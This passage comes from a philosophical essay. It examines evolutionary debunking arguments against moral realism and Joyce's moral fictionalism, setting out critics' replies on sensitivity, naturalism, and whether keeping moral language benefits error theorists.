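Joyce says that "moral concepts may be innate even if moral beliefs are not". Evolution may therefore explain why a woman can think of acts as wrong without explaining why she thinks eating meat is wrong. But the argument's conclusion is about beliefs.

Joyce answers with another pill, which makes you form beliefs about Napoleon without implanting any particular one. Random triggers in your surroundings then determine which beliefs you form. Joyce is right that discovering this should undermine all of them, but that is because the triggers have nothing to do with Napoleon. Someone who got the concept of Napoleon from a pill and then spent ten years studying him in the French archives would have excellent grounds for many beliefs about him. Joyce therefore has to show that the other influences on our moral beliefs, including argument and reflection,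 are as unconnected with moral truth as natural selection was.

Toner (2011), in *Evolution, naturalism, and the worthwhile*, denies that Joyce can infer from the origin of moral beliefs that they lack justification. Toner argues that developed moralities "co-opt" the evolved moral sense and put it to new uses, so that moral judgments can transcend the process that made them possible. His example is Aristotelian eudaimonism, which bases ethics on an account of human flourishing. In his view, only moral arguments can vindicate or debunk such a morality.

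Singer thinks some moral principles are too abstract for natural selection to have produced. We can easily see how evolution could account for common convictions, such as that doctors may withdraw life support from a dying patient in pain but may not give the same patient a lethal injection. It is much harder to see why evolution would have led anyone to Henry Sidgwick's principle that, from the point of view of the universe, one individual's good matters no more than another's, because selection should have favoured partiality to oneself, one's relatives and one's group. This is a good reason to doubt that selection explains the principle, but it does not show what does. Singer leaves open whether there are any self-evident moral axioms.

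William FitzPatrick has offered a fuller account of how reflection could reach moral truth. He says we judge the Taliban's treatment of girls to be wrong because we see that it is unjust, cruel and demeaning, and recognise that these features make it wrong. On his account, the wrongness then helps to explain the belief. McKay (2023), in *Can Rational Reflection Save Moral Knowledge from Debunking?*, replies that nobody can begin to reflect on whether an act is wrong without already having some notion of what makes acts wrong. If that notion came from earlier reflection, the earlier reflection needed a starting point too, and so on back to dispositions that nobody reasoned their way into. McKay thinks evolution shaped those dispositions. He compares FitzPatrick to a lab assistant who tells a scientist with bad data not to worry, because careful reflection will correct it.

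FitzPatrick complains that this begs the question by assuming that our moral beliefs are mostly garbage. McKay answers that he assumes only that the inputs to reflection are probably misleading, and argues from there to a conclusion about its outputs. Even so, the analogy is too strong. The scientist knows that his data are inaccurate, whereas we know at most that natural selection did not select our moral beliefs for accuracy. McKay's comparison with colour-blindness is fairer. A person who learns that she is red-green colour-blind cannot restore her confidence that a wall is green by looking at it again, and people who doubt their moral intuitions cannot remove the doubt by consulting them again. Toner and FitzPatrick are right that reflection changes what we believe, but they have not shown that it gives us a way to check the beliefs we started with.

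### Facts about cooperation

A naturalist can accept everything Joyce says about the origin of moral judgment and still think that such judgment tracked moral facts. Sinclair gives the example of Jo, who believes that the water in the pipes has frozen. We can explain her belief by saying that the H₂O in the pipes has frozen, without using the word "water". The belief is still responsive to the truth, because water is H₂O. Similarly, if moral facts are identical with some of the facts in the evolutionary explanation, then that explanation includes moral facts even if it uses no moral terms.

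*Evolution and the possibility of moral realism* (Carruthers and James, 2008) made an early case against Joyce on this point. *Evolution and Moral Realism* (Sterelny and Fraser, 2017) proposes in detail that moral facts are facts about cooperation and the practices that support or undermine it. Some sets of norms would bring a group large gains from cooperation and distribute them well enough to keep the arrangement stable. On this account, a moral truth is a maxim that belongs to one of the best or nearly best of these sets. The paper argues that which norms work is an objective matter, and that people who recognised the ones that work did better, partly because others chose those people as partners. Selection therefore favoured true moral beliefs for roughly the same reason it favoured counting leopards correctly.

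Sterelny and Fraser claim only a partial vindication. Some norms may simply coordinate people, as the steps of a dance do, or distinguish one group from another, and these have no independent facts to match. They compare morality with folk astronomy, which guided people successfully despite badly mistaken beliefs about the heavens. Their proposal ties moral truth to stable cooperation within a group, so they would need to deal with the awkward case of a group that cooperates very well in robbing its neighbours.

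Joyce replies to naturalists that the facts they offer lack practical clout. A hunter who can secretly keep the meat and cares nothing for the group may have no reason to share it, even though sharing supports cooperation. Sterelny and Fraser largely concede this. They accept that acting morally is sometimes against a person's interests, and that moral facts move us only because of what human beings happen to be like. They say that objective moral authority, if it is anything, is our habit of sticking to moral commitments without recalculating each time. Whether that is enough depends on whether moral claims presuppose clout. Joyce has not shown that all of them do, and his rejection of naturalism is only as secure as that claim.

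### Would we believe it anyway?

Even if no moral fact helps explain why we hold our moral beliefs, it may not follow that those beliefs are unjustified. Sinclair points out that we are justified in believing that the sun will rise tomorrow, although tomorrow's sunrise does not help explain why we believe it. Joyce therefore needs to show that moral beliefs are independent of moral facts in a stronger sense than this.

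Many philosophers have tried to link the origin of moral beliefs to their lack of justification through the idea of *sensitivity*. A sensitive belief is one you would not hold if it were false. In Joyce's example, a pill makes you believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. That belief is insensitive, because you would hold it even if he had won. If evolution would have given us the same moral beliefs whatever the moral truth, they are insensitive too.

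Sinclair replies with the case of Jones, who is torturing someone. Sinclair judges that this is wrong, partly because evolution gave him a capacity for moral judgment and partly because Jones is causing unwanted agony. Suppose the torture is wrong because it causes unwanted agony. If what Jones was doing were not wrong, it would not be causing unwanted agony, and Sinclair would not judge it wrong. So the judgment is sensitive, even though the explanation for it does not include the claim that the torture is wrong.

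The example assumes that torture is wrong, which seems to be what a sceptic asks us to prove. Sinclair says the assumption is legitimate because the burden of proof lies with the debunker, who claims that insensitivity *follows* from the evolutionary explanation. One possible case in which the explanation holds and the belief is sensitive refutes that claim. He is right, and he does not beg the question. But the example would not reassure anyone who had begun to doubt that torture is wrong. Paranoid John could defend his beliefs in the same way. Suppose he thinks Sally is plotting only when she smiles. If her smiles really were part of a plot, his beliefs about her would be sensitive, but we would still want to know why he connects smiles with plots.

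Sensitivity also sets the wrong standard for justification. A detective who follows good evidence to the wrong suspect has a justified belief, but no false belief is sensitive, because its holder believes it even though it is false. Sinclair notes that in 2016 Joyce himself discussed the difficulties of assessing such "if it were false" claims. One difficulty is that many philosophers think basic moral principles are necessarily true. If they are, it is unclear what imagining them false would involve.

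### Do we need an account of how moral facts shape belief?

Sinclair finds a better argument in the pill cases. We can explain our moral beliefs without assuming that they are true, and we have no believable account of how moral facts could have helped produce them. We do have such an account for our beliefs about boulders, since light bounces off boulders into our eyes. Perhaps the two points about our moral beliefs together leave those beliefs unjustified.

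Coherence among moral beliefs is not enough to justify them, since a perfectly coherent set of beliefs can be false. Some philosophers say instead that we may presume our beliefs justified until someone gives us a reason to doubt them. Joyce has suggested that an account of the origins of our moral beliefs that never presupposes their truth may "neutralize" this presumption. Clarke-Doane argues in *Debunking and Dispensability* (2016) that there seems to be no satisfactory explanation of how it could. Sinclair is more sympathetic to the demand for an account but thinks we can meet it.

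His reply begins with a pill we know almost nothing about. Someone tells us that it gave us the concept of X, but doesn't tell us what X is. We cannot conclude that facts about X had no influence on our beliefs, because X might be one of the pill's ingredients. The example of the Napoleon pills is convincing only because we already know that Napoleon was a man who had nothing to do with them. So anyone who claims that moral facts could not have shaped our beliefs has to assume something about what moral facts are.

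On some views, an act is wrong if it tends to produce a certain reaction in certain people under certain conditions. We can then find out whether it is wrong by putting ourselves in those conditions and seeing how we react. Joyce rejects such views because they cannot supply clout.

If moral facts do not depend on our reactions, we need to assume something about which things are good or wrong. Sinclair accepts that this is not always acceptable. A friend who claims to talk to ghosts should not begin explaining how she does it by assuming that her aunt's ghost lives in the attic. But an account of how we perceive boulders has to begin with assumptions of the same sort, such as that we have bodies and sense organs and live among solid objects. We then use the account to correct some of the beliefs we began with. Sinclair proposes to treat morality as we treat perception, and we might start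 by assuming that goodness has something to do with meeting human needs. If moral judgment evolved to support cooperation, as Joyce says, we would then expect it to respond to facts about people's needs, and so to some moral facts.

Joyce thinks no account of this sort is believable. Utilitarians and Kantians each have one, but people outside each group think it is mistaken. Joyce suggests it would not be very surprising if all of them were mistaken. Sinclair answers that we need only a few approximately true judgments to get started, not a complete moral theory.

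The comparison with boulders is still too favorable to moral beliefs. People who are wrong about where the boulders are will walk into one, but nothing comparable happens to people who are wrong about what is good. Sinclair replies that demanding such tests assumes that moral theory must resemble science. He may be right, but the friend in his ghost example could give the same reply. Sinclair does show that Joyce's argument needs some assumption about moral facts, but not that someone unsure whether moral facts exist ought to accept Sinclair's starting points.

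Joyce could rely on his arguments against the alternatives. He argues that facts that depend on our reactions lack clout, as do natural facts, and that we have no need to posit moral facts of any other kind. Sinclair objects that the appeal to evolution would then be superfluous, because if we know that there are no moral facts, we already know that no belief in them is justified. Berker makes a similar complaint about the 2001 version. Joyce might take a middle position and say that nobody has *established* any of the alternatives, without claiming to have refuted them all. An account of where moral beliefs came from would then still matter, because it would remove the trust we give our beliefs by default.

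Joyce's later position is close to this. In a 2016 reply to critics, "Confessions of a Modest Debunker", he wrote that the argument "has teeth only if certain metaethical arguments succeed". On this view, an evolutionary history undermines moral beliefs only if other arguments rule out the accounts on which moral facts would have shaped those beliefs. Joyce no longer expected the history to be enough on its own, but he still accepted it. The abstract of his *Essays in Moral Skepticism* (2016) describes moral thinking as probably an adaptation, useful because it strengthened social cohesion and not because it tracked truths.

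### The argument from unreliability

Joyce's 2024 book mostly leaves out evolutionary debunking, but its argument from the unreliability of moral intuitions has a similar target. Jaquet thinks Joyce's reasons for distrusting these intuitions fail when examined closely.

We usually find out that an instrument is unreliable by comparing its readings with the truth or with a better instrument. A sceptic who uses an argument of this form against all moral beliefs can make neither comparison. He can point out that people's intuitions conflict, so some of them must be wrong, but that does not show that all of them are untrustworthy. In *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs*, Kumar and May (2019) raise a related dilemma for sweeping arguments, whether they appeal to evolution, emotion or the wording of a question. Either the suspect influence is not a main basis of the beliefs, or it is one but does not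 make them unjustified. Kumar and May expect empirical debunking to work better on narrower targets.

Joyce uses the argument from unreliability in his case for error theory, but on its own the argument would support only the view he defended in *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), that moral beliefs are unjustified.

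## Whether to keep moral language without believing it

People who come to accept error theory have usually spent their lives thinking that lying is wrong and that cheats deserve punishment, and the people around them still think so. Philosophers call the question of what to do with these habits of thought the "now what" problem. Abolitionists advise giving up moral thought and talk, while conservationists advise keeping moral beliefs. Fictionalists, including Joyce, advise dropping the beliefs but continuing to think and talk in moral terms. Morris notes that most self-described error theorists want to preserve morality's role in people's lives.

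Whether people should keep using moral language after they stop believing it is a practical question, like whether they should have another glass of wine. Error theorists cannot treat it as a moral question, because they think that nobody morally ought to do anything. Joyce accepts practical advice of this kind, since his case for error theory rules out only reasons that apply to people whatever they want. In *The Myth of Morality*, he therefore compares the possible policies by how well each would satisfy the preferences of the people who adopt it.

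That calculation is hard because many of our preferences are mixed up with our moral beliefs. The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives the example of watching a film about factory farming and wanting the practice to stop. He thinks a fictionalist has to separate the desires that rest on mistaken moral beliefs from those that don't, and he doesn't see how to do it. The difficulty matters less when someone is deciding whether to keep a promise to a friend, since most people want to keep their friends whatever they think about morality.

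### How the fiction works

In *Moral Fictionalism* (2011), Joyce starts with an error theorist called David, who lives among people with ordinary moral beliefs. The thought of anyone punching a baby sickens David, and he wants people who do it dealt with severely. If a neighbour asks his opinion, he could explain his non-moral grounds for opposing it, but that would take a long time and the neighbour would probably misunderstand. So he says that punching babies is morally wrong. Joyce admits that this is a lie but thinks it is harmless, unless the neighbour was asking about David's philosophical views.

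David is only choosing convenient words. Joyce's more ambitious proposal is that error theorists should let moral thoughts influence their decisions. A fictionalist of this kind classifies acts as fair or wrong, gets angry with cheats and feels guilty when she lets someone down. Meanwhile, she isn't thinking about error theory, much as people absorbed in a film aren't thinking about the cinema. But if someone seriously asks her whether anything is really wrong, she says no. Because she remains disposed to say this, Joyce calls her attitude acceptance without belief, or "nondoxastic acceptance".

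Suppose Anna has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday. That morning someone invites her to the beach, which she would enjoy 5 units more than carrying boxes. She values her friend's trust at 20 units. On a calm day she would estimate a one in two chance of losing it if she broke her promise. That is an expected loss of 10 units, so she would help her friend move. But now she wants to go to the beach, and it occurs to her that her friend's brother will probably help and that she could say she was ill. She lowers her estimate to one in five, which reduces the expected loss to 4, and she goes. Temptation has distorted her estimate of the risk, although her arithmetic is correct and she values the friendship as much as before.

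If Anna believed in moral obligations, she might think "I promised, so I must not go" and never make the estimate. As a fictionalist, she can have the same thought, though in a philosophy seminar she would deny having any such obligation. Joyce hopes the thought will still stop her deliberating, which is what he thinks conscience evolved to do. If it doesn't, she still has her original reason to help, which is that she wants to keep her friend's trust.

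Joyce supports this hope by noting that things we don't believe can easily move us. People cry over fictional characters, and advertisers use jingles to get them to spend money. He also mentions that smells and messy rooms can affect moral judgments, but doubts about the experiments on disgust make this weak support. Films are not an ideal comparison either, because someone frightened by a film generally stays in his seat, whereas Anna's fiction has to make her give up a day at the beach.

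### Self-distraction

In 2001 Joyce described the fictionalist's attitude as a kind of make-believe and compared the fictionalist's moral remarks to an actor's lines. That makes the attitude sound easy to drop. The 2024 book instead describes it as self-distraction. *Yes to moral fictionalism; no to religious fictionalism* (Joyce 2024) traces the idea to Coleridge's "suspension of disbelief" and to John Stuart Mill's solution to the paradox of happiness. The paradox is that people who constantly aim at happiness tend not to achieve it.

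Ingram's *What Should Fictionalists Say About…?* (2025) discusses Joyce's example of Janet, whose ultimate aim is to be happy. She achieves this better if she forgets about happiness and treats stamp collecting as worthwhile for its own sake. When she reflects, she admits that it isn't, but she has no wish to drop the pretence, because it serves her well. Joyce thinks that, similarly, we often secure Humean values, which depend on what people want, better by thinking in terms of Kantian values, which would bind us whatever we wanted, even though there are none.

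Ingram points out that stamps have little to do with happiness, so they take Janet's mind off it. A fictionalist, by contrast, thinks about morality to forget that there are no moral facts. Ingram compares this to a man who collects hats to distract himself from going bald. The comparison probably exaggerates the problem, since someone thinking about a promise is mostly thinking about her friend and the boxes, not about moral facts. But it may fit people who work on metaethics.

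Janet's case also differs from Anna's because Janet may come to care about stamps for their own sake after a few years, and then she is no longer pretending. Anna might likewise come to care about keeping promises for its own sake. But then an ordinary desire would keep her from the beach, and she would not need the fiction that she is obliged to stay.

### The abolitionist and conservationist alternatives

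Abolitionists argue that moral thinking does more harm than good, for example by making people more hostile in disputes. People may find it harder to compromise with an opponent they think is wicked than with one they think just wants something different. Richard Garner, a leading abolitionist, edited *The End of Morality* (2019) with Joyce. Several of its twelve essays test the case for abolition on particular subjects, such as social oppression and climate change.

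Joyce concedes a good deal to abolitionism. In 2011 he wrote that he could easily imagine people getting on very well without moral judgments, and in some respects better, since nobody could use moral concepts to promote wars. They could still decide to be kind, repay their debts, and restrain people who hurt others. Herbert (2024) likewise suggests that a society that stopped talking about objective morality might not look very different from ours. Joyce objects, however, that moral thinking is a familiar tool that suits human psychology, and that eliminating it would probably weaken people's motivation in some way.

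Abolitionism may also be better for people who find error theory distressing. Ingram notes that psychologists often consider distraction a poor way to cope in the long term, because it leaves the source of the stress in place. Someone upset to find that justice is unreal might do better to accept this and look for advantages in it. Joyce doesn't offer fictionalism as a way of coping, and he allows that it suits some people better than others.

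Jonas Olson defends conservationism, the view that error theorists should go on believing moral claims in everyday life while remaining disposed to accept error theory in settings such as the seminar room. This view is attractive because, if moral belief strengthens self-control, people who keep the belief keep all of the benefit. But Joyce had argued in 2001, before Olson made this proposal, that believing things against the evidence is a harmful habit, because we generally do better by aiming at the truth. In 2024 he added that a fictionalist can drop a rule that works against her long-term interests more easily than a true believer can. Morris finds Joyce's case against conservationism generally convincing.

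But the 2024 version of fictionalism is much closer to conservationism than the 2001 version was. Joyce now says that in everyday life the fictionalist's attitude feels just like belief, and that she will hardly notice that it isn't. Her attitude differs from belief because she is disposed to deny moral claims when someone asks seriously, but Olson's conservationist has much the same disposition. Joyce and Olson may disagree about whether the everyday attitude counts as belief, but by Joyce's own test only practical differences matter. The main practical advantage he can still claim for fictionalism is that fictionalists are more willing to revise their rules.

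### Rules that are final but open to revision

Morris thinks this advantage conflicts with the purpose of the fiction. Joyce wants the fictionalist's principles to have a "no-questions-asked finality", but he also wants her to know that she adopted them for practical reasons and can recalibrate them when circumstances change. If Anna knows this, she can ask on Saturday morning whether her rule about promises needs recalibrating. Morris concludes that this knowledge may weaken or even eliminate the rule's power to motivate her. For the same reason, he doubts that her attitude could feel just like genuine moral belief.

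Anna could deal with this by reviewing her rules only when nothing is tempting her. She would treat the rule as final on Saturday and consider in a calmer week whether it was helping her. This removes the inconsistency, but it doesn't guarantee that she will wait, because a tempted person can usually find a reason to make an exception, even to the rule about when to review rules.

It also gives abolitionists a reply. If Anna can stick to a rule between reviews, she might manage just as well with a personal policy of never breaking promises, without pretending that she is morally obliged to follow it. Joyce's proposal requires the moral thought to help her more than a firm resolution would. That is an empirical question, and in 2011 he acknowledged that he had only hinted at the evidence for the fiction's practical benefits.

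### Is morality beneficial on balance?

Even if moral thoughts make people stick to rules, that is a benefit only if the rules are good. Morris objects that Joyce largely assumes morality does more good than harm. Morris cites moral arguments about individual rights that have obstructed gun control and vaccination in the United States. He grants that moral arguments helped end slavery, but points out that slavery's defenders used them too.

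Morris also blames morality for the deaths in history's wars, which by some estimates exceed a billion, on the grounds that no large war could have happened without moral arguments. But wars have other causes, and by the same reasoning morality should get credit for any war that moral objections prevented.

His statistical evidence comes from Stankov and Lee's *Nastiness, morality and religiosity in 33 nations* (2016). They gave 20 social attitude scales to 6,938 people, mostly university students. They used factor analysis, which looks for a few dimensions underlying many related answers, and found three, which they named Morality, Nastiness and Religiosity. Stankov's *Low Correlations between Intelligence and Big Five Personality Traits* (2018) explains that Nastiness includes accepting violence as a way to solve social problems. Morality includes endorsing principles that help people live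 together and encourage selfless behaviour.

According to Morris, eight of the ten countries that scored lowest on morality were less favourable to violence than average, while seven of the ten that scored highest were more favourable. He adds that the countries most favourable to violence correspond closely to those the 2012 Global Peace Index rated most violent. He also says that morality and violence go together among individuals, but Stankov and Lee report that Morality and Nastiness did not correlate, and that only Religiosity correlated with both.

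The evidence for Morris's claim comes from comparing countries. South East Asia, South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa scored high on all three dimensions, while Europe and the English-speaking countries scored low. These regions also differ in wealth, religion and political history, any of which might affect attitudes to both morality and violence. People in violent places may also insist on moral rules because they need them more. Stankov adds that countries differ very little in Morality, so the gap between the top ten and the bottom ten may be small.

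Even a strong correlation would not settle whether error theorists should keep moral language. Morality scores measure how strongly people endorse certain values, not whether they think those values bind everyone. Since people make moral judgments in all 33 countries, comparing the countries cannot show what would happen if people stopped making them, or made them without believing them. Morris claims only that morality's defenders can't assume it does more good than harm, not that he has shown it does more harm than good.

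Joyce replies that he is asking what attitude a population of error theorists should adopt, not how well morality has served past or present believers. Well-informed error theorists would keep only the parts of morality that had been shown to do good. Their moral talk would not deceive anyone either. Since everyone would know that nobody believed it, calling an act wrong would be a conventional shorthand, not an assertion. But a morality selected for its usefulness to the people who adopt it might differ a good deal from ours. For example, it might leave out duties to people who can never do anything in return.

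Morris answers that most people sincerely believe their moral views, and that some of those views lead them to do harm. A fictionalist who uses moral language as they do may reinforce their beliefs when she could be working to change them. She also can't turn her moral remarks into shorthand, because what counts as an assertion depends partly on how the audience takes it, as Joyce accepts. She can revise her private thoughts, but when she tells her neighbours that torture is evil, she asserts something she doesn't believe.

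Morris is right that advice for a population of error theorists may not suit a single error theorist living among believers. But one person's remarks will have little effect on her neighbours' convictions, while Anna's private thought that she must not break her promise could help her this Saturday whatever they believe. In 2011 Joyce asked only that the fiction benefit some people some of the time. Whether it does depends mainly on whether people like Anna can be moved by an obligation they don't believe in, and little on morality's record in whole societies.
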